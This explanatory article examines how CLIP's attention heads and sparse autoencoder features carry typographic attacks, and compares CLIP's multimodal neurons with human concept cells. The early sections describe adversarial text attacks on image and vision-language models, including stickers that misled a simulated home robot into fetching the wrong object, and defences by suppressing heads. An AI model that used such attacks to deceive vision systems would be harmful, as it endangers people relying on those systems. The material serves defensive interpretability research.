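*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoder features covered concepts ten times better than CLIP's own neurons did. In the deeper layers, 10–15% of the features were steerable, meaning they could be used to control the model's output, and steering them gave the best defence against typographic attacks reported until then. If the coverage figure is right, most of CLIP's concepts are hard to find by examining single neurons.

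The Virginia group combined features with heads in its November 2026 paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can mix the outputs of several heads in one feature. The researchers gave each head in the last fifth of the layers its own dictionary of features, so every feature belongs to exactly one head.

The features responded either to pictures that look alike, such as those of Siamese cats or mallards, or to pictures that have only their text in common. One of the text features responded to images containing words like "Tamron", a brand of camera lens, and "Tabor". These words are unrelated in meaning but spelled similarly, so the feature responds to their spelling.

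This difference makes it possible to find reading heads without specifying where the text is. For each feature, the researchers calculated a "clarity score", the average cosine similarity between all pairs of CLIP vectors for the images that activated it most. The score is high for the Siamese cats and low for unrelated pictures that share only some lettering. Heads with many low-scoring features are probably reading heads.

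Written words can distort the clarity score when it is computed with CLIP's own vectors. The researchers wrote words from a set of five on 2,500 test images and scored the heads again. In ViT-B, the rank correlation between the clarity scores and the measured effect of suppressing each head dropped from 0.61 to 0.17. CLIP gives similar vectors to pictures that carry the same word, so jumbled groups of images looked coherent. With vectors from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, the correlation was 0.59.

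Two more tests help separate what the heads attend to from what they pass on. Real words and scrambled letter shapes produced similar rankings of the heads, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B and 0.79 in ViT-H, so the heads evidently attend to anything that looks like writing. In ViT-B, even a blank border worked nearly as well as words, so some of its supposed reading heads may just attend to the edges of pictures. The features inside the heads are more selective. When the images carried 100 different words, 69% of the text features in one layer of ViT-B had the same word on at least half of the ten images that activated them most strongly.

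### How much the November results add

The researchers suppressed the chosen heads by setting α to 1. When they chose heads by clarity score, average accuracy across five models rose from 45.6% to 82.4% on the photographs with sticky notes and from 55.1% to 69.9% on RTA-100. It fell by 1.0 point on ordinary pictures. ViT-bigG's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 3.3 points, but by only 0.4 when the program suppressed a head only on images where the head's output was unusually strong.

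The largest gain in accuracy was 46.9 points, for ViT-H on the sticky notes. The July paper had reported a gain of 36.1 points for the same model and photographs. Most of the difference comes from the starting accuracy, which was 46.1% in July and 39.4% in November. The final accuracies were closer, at 82.2% and 86.2%. With fewer than 200 photographs, that four-point gap could easily be chance.

A comparison with random heads supports the choice. The researchers drew 20 random sets of the same size from the same layers of each model. Suppressing these sets changed accuracy on pictures with text by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model, and considerably reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures. The selected heads did better than all 20 random sets in every model, but only slightly in ViT-bigG, where they gained 12.8 points and the best random set gained 12.6.

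The separate dictionaries matter less for the defence than one might expect. A ranking based only on the direct effect of attention on each head's output, without a dictionary, predicted the heads' importance slightly better than the same kind of score computed from the dictionaries. The clarity score does require the dictionaries, and we know from them that some features follow spelling.

### Later models

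Newer models are still vulnerable. Accuracy fell by an average of 26 points across 99 models on the handwritten notes that Westerhoff and colleagues photographed. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 dropped from 99.1% to 40.1%, while models from the later SigLIP family, which is trained with a different loss, scored between 84% and 87%.

Misleading text also lowers the accuracy of models that combine an image encoder with a language model. In the Virginia group's November tests, Gemma 3 12B answered 94.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly on clean pictures and 46.1% on the hardest pictures with misleading text. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the figures were 94.9% and 64.5%. Suppressing reading heads improved these two models' accuracy by only one to three points and did not help a third family, InternVL3.5. In Gemma, suppressing random heads helped about as much on the easier attacks. These results make sense if the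 language model receives all the image patches, because information about the text can then reach it through many of them.

Iranmanesh and Liu tested the attack in a simulated home. They modified a robot's software so that CLIP could overrule its usual object detector, and placed stickers with the name of the object the robot was looking for. The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 episodes, and in some of them the robot picked up the wrong object and delivered it.

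### How the heads fit the neuron explanation

The attention-head and neuron explanations are compatible because they could describe two steps in one process. A head moves information from a patch with writing on it, but earlier layers, which contain neurons, have already computed that information. The 2021 explanation concerns another step, in which the model merges the written word with the thing it names. Turning off the heads mostly stops the attack, wherever that merging would have happened.

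A transformer-based CLIP model could link written letters to a concept in at least three places. Neurons at the patches could do it before an attention head moves the information, or neurons at the class token could do it afterwards. The image encoder could also output little more than the spelling, which would then be matched to the typed class name. The features for similar spellings support this last possibility, at least for some words. However, the experiments were not designed to distinguish between the three, because the misleading text was generally the name of another class, as in the "iPod" and "pizza" attacks. They did not test attacks in which dollar signs make CLIP classify an image as a piggy bank.

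The head experiments are evidence against a strong version of the 2021 account, in which CLIP stores a word and its object as one thing. In *Dyslexify*, switching off the reading heads lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one percentage point, so recognising a real banana can't depend much on the heads that carry the word "banana". Materzyńska's projections had already separated spelling from visual content in the final vector, and the head experiments show that the two reach that vector largely through different parts of the network.

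None of this transfers directly to the model in which OpenAI found the finance neuron. A CLIP ResNet has no class token passing through its layers, and its only attention heads are in the final pooling step, after the multimodal neurons. Those heads might still give more weight to positions with text, but Bu and Gandelsman used their decomposition of the model to outline objects and track changes in a dataset, not to study typographic attacks.

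Existing tools could show where a transformer-based CLIP model connects dollar signs with piggy banks. One could write dollar signs on photographs of dogs, take what the reading heads add to the class token, and compare it with the sentence vectors for "a dollar sign" and "a piggy bank". If this contribution pointed towards "a piggy bank" more than the contribution from a meaningless symbol did, the layers before those heads would have made the connection. If it pointed only towards "a dollar sign", the connection would have to come later, from neurons at the class token or from the text encoder.

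## How far CLIP's neurons resemble concept cells

Goh and colleagues introduced CLIP's neurons as artificial counterparts of the Halle Berry cell. They also compared the Trump neuron to the unit in the human brain that responded to pictures of Bill Clinton, and a Star Wars neuron to the cell that responded to Luke Skywalker and Yoda. CLIP had no Jennifer Aniston neuron, but it had one for the television series *Friends* that fired for her.

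People have cells that respond both to a thing and to its written name, yet they don't mistake an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod. How much this tells us about typographic attacks on CLIP depends on how closely CLIP's neurons resemble those cells.

OpenAI made a bolder case in its blog post, writing that many of CLIP's categories "appear to mirror" neurons in the medial temporal lobe, such as those for emotions, animals and famous people. It also suggested that artificial and natural vision may share abstraction as a mechanism.

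In their article, Goh and colleagues avoided the term "grandmother neurons" because CLIP's neurons also respond to associated things, which many neuroscientists would not expect of a grandmother neuron. They were also wary of "concept neurons", a term others had used for the biological cells, and preferred to think of a CLIP neuron as the visual version of a topic feature. This claim is weaker because a topic can have vague boundaries and need not refer to one particular person or object.

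### Selectivity

A concept cell's response to a picture is close to all or nothing. Rey and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the number of spikes a unit fired in a single showing of a picture. For 33 of their 35 units, the classifier could tell a person who activated the unit from one who did not. It could tell apart the individual pictures that activated the same unit in only seven cases. Reducing each response to "yes" or "no" gave a similar result, so the exact strength of a response carried little extra information.

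The Trump neuron's response is more graded than a concept cell's. Goh and colleagues described it as a "landscape of person-associations" in which Trump is the highest peak and people like Mike Pence are lower ones. Some of this difference may come from how the responses are measured. Researchers can read a CLIP neuron's activation exactly, but a concept cell may fire only a few spikes each time a stimulus is shown, which makes a weak response hard to distinguish from none.

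Concept cells have also been tested on far fewer stimuli than CLIP's neurons. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) points out that directly testing whether a cell responds to only one concept appears impossible, because it would require enormous numbers of other stimuli. The test is easy for CLIP, and OpenAI's researchers went through millions of images. If someone could show a patient a million pictures, the Halle Berry cell might turn out to respond to as many loosely related things as the Spider-Man neuron does.

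Some neuroscientists think that these cells are more visual than the name "concept cell" implies. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* describes a theory in which each cell responds to faces from one region of a space of visual features, and tests for the same kind of code in artificial units. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* extends the idea to objects, using recordings from 1,204 neurons in 15 patients who saw 500 ImageNet photographs. The features came from the last convolutional layer of a deep network. If this theory is right, a cell might respond to two people because they look alike, and the cells would have more in common with ordinary vision networks.

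Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, reject the theory for faces because the main study showed each picture only once and used a low threshold, so many responses could be false positives. The responses also came after about 438 milliseconds, which they consider too late for visual perception. Visual similarity also can't explain why a cell responds to a written name, although it might explain some of the many cells that respond only to pictures.

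### Photographs, names and pronouns

Both kinds of neuron can respond to photographs, drawings and written names, but there are no comparable figures for how often they do. In the 2020 recordings by Rey and colleagues, 77% of the responses to a person generalised across photographs, and 28% also extended to both the written and the spoken name. OpenAI's survey of 50 CLIP neurons did not count such responses.

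CLIP doesn't process sound, but Goh and colleagues suggested that its text encoder might offer an analogy to hearing a name. They found the match between the text and image encoders less interesting than the response to written words in pictures, because CLIP is trained directly to produce that match.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga also write that human hippocampal neurons that respond to a particular person can become active again when the patient encounters a pronoun referring to that person. The word "she" doesn't name anyone in particular, so the response must depend on whom the patient takes it to mean. A picture of the word "she" gives CLIP no context to identify the person.

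### Associations

The most famous concept cell and CLIP's *Friends* neuron both connect Jennifer Aniston with the series, but possibly in different ways. The human cell responded to Aniston and her co-star Lisa Kudrow, but not to other cast members. Arruda and Quian Quiroga conclude that the link between the two actresses came from the patient's own experience, and that the cell did not represent the category "cast of *Friends*". They report a similar cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both acted in *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky.

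A neuron for the topic *Friends* should respond to all the main actors. One could test this by running photographs of each actor through CLIP, preferably taken outside the series so that the neuron isn't responding to the set or the logo. If it responded to Aniston and Kudrow but not the others, it would look more like the human cell.

Concept cells also seem to respond more equally to associated people than CLIP's neurons do. In earlier recordings that Rey and colleagues reanalysed, a cell's responses to pictures of two different people or things differed significantly in strength in only 14% of pairs. CLIP's Trump neuron, by contrast, responds much more strongly to Trump than to Pence. But the 14% figure covers only pairs in which both pictures triggered a clear response, so it leaves out the weak associations that would most resemble CLIP's.

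According to Arruda and Quian Quiroga, the hippocampus stores arbitrary links from personal experience, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, organises general knowledge into categories and subcategories. CLIP is also partly organised into categories and subcategories. It has neurons for the Northern Hemisphere, the United States and the US West Coast, and its neurons for birds support many different bird classes.

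By this distinction, the anterior (front) temporal lobe might be a better comparison for CLIP. According to one influential theory, this region combines what a thing looks like, what it is called and how people use it into a single concept. Recordings from single neurons there are scarce, so nobody can yet make the comparison neuron by neuron.

### Sparseness

CLIP has far fewer neurons than the medial temporal lobe, where Waydo and colleagues estimated that a picture activates 0.2% to 1% of neurons. The same fraction of the 2,560 neurons in CLIP's last convolutional layer would be only about 5 to 26. OpenAI's sparse probe suggests that CLIP spreads useful information more widely, because the probe lost a lot of accuracy when limited to about three neurons per class.

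Human cells also vary widely around the average. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* found that a model assuming the same sparseness for every neuron fits the recordings extremely poorly, while a model with two groups fits better. In the hippocampus, about 7% of cells each respond to 2.6% of the pictures and nearly all the others are almost silent, so researchers mostly study an unusually responsive minority.

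CLIP's representation of a person also seems less redundant than the brain's. A familiar person activates roughly two million cells in the human medial temporal lobe, so losing one should make no noticeable difference. CLIP seems to have a single neuron devoted mainly to Trump, and switching it off could matter more.

### Recognition and memory

In their introduction, Goh and colleagues quote Quian Quiroga's description of the human cells as lying at "the far end of the transformation from metric, visual shapes to conceptual" information. His original words were "conceptual memory-related information", and he went on to explain how people connect what they see with their memories. Goh and colleagues acknowledged in a note that they had left out the part about memory because it was less relevant to their work, though the neuroscientists consider memory the cells' main purpose.

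CLIP can't classify anything without the layer that contains the multimodal neurons, whereas people can recognise faces without much of the medial temporal lobe. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* cites patients, including H.M., who could no longer form new memories of events after damage to this region but still recognised faces they had learned before it.

The same paper, which Quian Quiroga co-wrote, proposes that visual areas in the temporal cortex recognise a picture within 100 to 200 milliseconds, and that concept cells fire later and bring up related memories and context. If so, the Halle Berry cell helps a person remember things about Berry after other neurons have recognised her.

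Concept cells can also change quickly. When researchers repeatedly pair a picture that activates a cell with one that does not, the cell can start responding to both within hours. Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that in about half of such cases, the cell responded as soon after the new picture appeared as it did after the old one. This suggests that the cell itself had changed, and that the new picture wasn't just reminding the patient of the old one. CLIP, by contrast, learned its associations in training, and they don't change when it classifies pictures.

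Language models may offer a closer match to concept cells' role in memory. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports "entity cells" in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Suppressing one of these cells made the model lose access to facts about one particular person or thing. For questions the model could normally answer, activating a single cell was enough to retrieve the right fact in most cases. The cells also still responded when a name was written differently. Results in other model families were weaker and less consistent.

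### A comparison with brain scans

Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2021) tested the comparison on brain data in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*. Leila Reddy, one of the co-authors, had also co-written the 2005 study of the Halle Berry cell. These neuroscientists wrote of "the discovery of concept cells in artificial networks", using the kind of term that Goh and colleagues had avoided.

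They used existing functional MRI scans of five healthy people who had each seen 50 photographs 35 times. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons, so it can't detect individual concept cells. Choksi and colleagues therefore compared whole patterns of activity. For every pair of photographs, they computed

distance(i, j) = 1 − r(i, j)

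where r is the correlation between the patterns for photographs i and j. With 50 photographs, this gives 1,225 distances. They computed the same distances from each model's internal activations and measured how well the two lists correlated. A high correlation means that the model and the brain region treat the same photographs as similar.

The models fell into three groups.

| Group | Models | Input |
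|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | CLIP's image encoder and three others trained with text or sound | Photographs |
| Visual | A standard ResNet-50 and seven variants | Photographs |
| Language | GPT-2, BERT and CLIP's text encoder | "a photo of" plus the class name |

Choksi and colleagues first checked whether the five people's brains responded similarly. They found no agreement across the hippocampus as a whole, where the average correlation between people was −0.012. They reasoned that few hippocampal cells respond to pictures, so they looked only at the voxels that responded most strongly to any photograph. The correlation between people was highest with about 30 voxels and fell sharply when they added more, so they used 30.

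In those voxels, the multimodal models as a group matched the brain significantly better than the visual or language models did. They reached the noise ceiling, the level of agreement between the five people. But a low ceiling is easier to reach, and the multimodal group also matched the brain better than the other groups in the fusiform area, a visual region.

The difference between CLIP and the standard ResNet was not significant, but this is weak evidence either way because the test may have been unable to produce a significant result. Choksi and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which in its usual two-sided form can't give a p-value below 2/32, or 0.0625, with five participants. That is above the 0.05 threshold, even if CLIP scored higher than the ResNet in all five brains. Grouping the models made a significant result possible, but all the models were still compared with the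 same five brains.

The experiment also used no pictures of written words, so it didn't test the property that makes CLIP's neurons multimodal. A more basic problem, according to Arruda and Quian Quiroga, is that functional MRI can't pick up the selective responses of concept cells, because neighbouring neurons in the medial temporal lobe usually respond to unrelated things. Choksi and colleagues found a broad similarity between multimodal models and a small part of the hippocampus, and that similarity could exist without concept cells.

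A later comparison, *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024), used brain scans of people who read words alongside pictures or in sentences. It examined the language and visual networks, not the hippocampus.

### Two pictures in one view

A typographic attack shows CLIP two concepts at once, such as an apple and an iPod. In the closest experiment on human cells, reported in *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons* (Cerf et al., 2010), patients used their own neurons to control a blend of two superimposed pictures. According to Caltech's *Controlling Individual Cortical Nerve Cells by Human Thought*, Cerf interviewed each of the 12 patients about their interests, showed them about 100 matching pictures, and selected four neurons that responded to four different pictures.

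In each trial, the patient briefly saw a target picture, such as one of Marilyn Monroe, and then an equal blend of the target and another picture, such as one of Michael Jackson. The patient had to make the target clearer by thinking about it. Every 100 milliseconds, a computer adjusted the blend according to the firing of the four neurons. If the Monroe neuron was more active than the Jackson neuron, Monroe generally became clearer.

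*An extension of the localist representation theory* reports that patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials, failed in 202 and ran out of time in 66. They therefore succeeded in 75% of the trials that didn't time out, compared with the 50% expected if they had no influence. The set-up may have magnified small advantages, because a clearer picture of Monroe should itself excite the Monroe neuron. But according to Caltech, patients could recover even when the wrong picture made up 90% of the blend.

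*Selective visual attention to drive cognitive brain–machine interfaces* notes the limitation that, with only four neurons, success means only that the target's neuron fired more or the other picture's neuron fired less. The experiment still shows that the same blend of pictures can produce different firing depending on what the person is thinking about. Some patients influenced the firing by repeating the target's name aloud.

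CLIP has no equivalent of this choice. Its image encoder finishes processing the picture before the model compares the result with any class description, so asking about the fruit or the writing can't change how its neurons respond.

### Awareness and attention

Other experiments keep the picture the same while the person's perception changes. When each eye sees a different picture, people usually perceive one at a time, and *Perceptual and contextual awareness* reports that these cells respond to the picture the person perceives. When researchers flashed a picture so briefly that patients recognised it only sometimes, the cells fired only when the patients recognised it.

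The match with perception isn't perfect. *Human single neuron activity precedes emergence of conscious perception* found that when each eye saw a different picture and perception switched spontaneously between them, selective cells started firing about a second before the switch. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review, describes many medial temporal neurons that responded to pictures patients didn't notice, though more weakly and later than to ones they noticed.

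*Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest experiment to a word competing with a picture. The researchers recorded from 12 patients, who saw a question such as "Bigger?" followed by two pictures and had to choose the picture that answered it. They identified 61 concept neurons, each of which responded to one of the four pictures in use and to questions containing its name.

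One neuron that responded to a picture of a tie fired again when a strawberry was shown next, because the patient had to compare the two. Of the 61 neurons, 33 behaved like this, with the second response coming about 400 milliseconds later than a normal one. The second response disappeared when patients only had to count coloured crosses on the screen. Across the concept neurons, it was also not detectable when patients judged which picture was brighter, which doesn't require thinking about what the pictures show.

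In another version, a written question named the tie, and patients then compared it with pictures of a pretzel and a strawberry. Between a quarter and a third of the concept neurons responded to their written concept and again during both pictures. A written word can therefore keep a tie neuron active while a person looks at a strawberry. The patient is thinking about a tie, but nothing suggests that the strawberry looks like one.

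### The labelled apple

None of these recordings used a picture with a conflicting name written on it. In Bausch and colleagues' experiment, the word came before the picture, and Cerf and colleagues blended two pictures. A direct test would be to show a patient a photograph of Halle Berry with "Jennifer Aniston" written across it, while recording from cells that respond to each of them. In half the trials, the patient would say who is in the photograph, and in the other half, whose name is written on it.

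If the Aniston cell fired strongly while the patient correctly answered "Halle Berry", the brain would be distinguishing the word from the face somewhere else. If the cell fired only when the patient was asked about the name, attention would be resolving the conflict between them before or at the concept cells.

Even without this experiment, everyday experience shows that neurons that respond to both a thing and its name are not enough to cause CLIP's error, since people have such neurons and can still see that a labelled apple is an apple. The human response to names may be too weak to cause mistakes, as most cells that respond to a picture show no detectable response to the name. But Bausch and colleagues' tie neuron did respond to the word, and its firing when the strawberry was shown did not make the participant mistake the strawberry for a tie.

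This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation, which also requires the classifier to compute its answer from the shared neurons. CLIP has to use these neurons, at least in part, because all its information about the picture passes through their layer. But people can apparently recognise an apple without their concept cells, attend to either the fruit or the note, and answer that it is an apple labelled "iPod".
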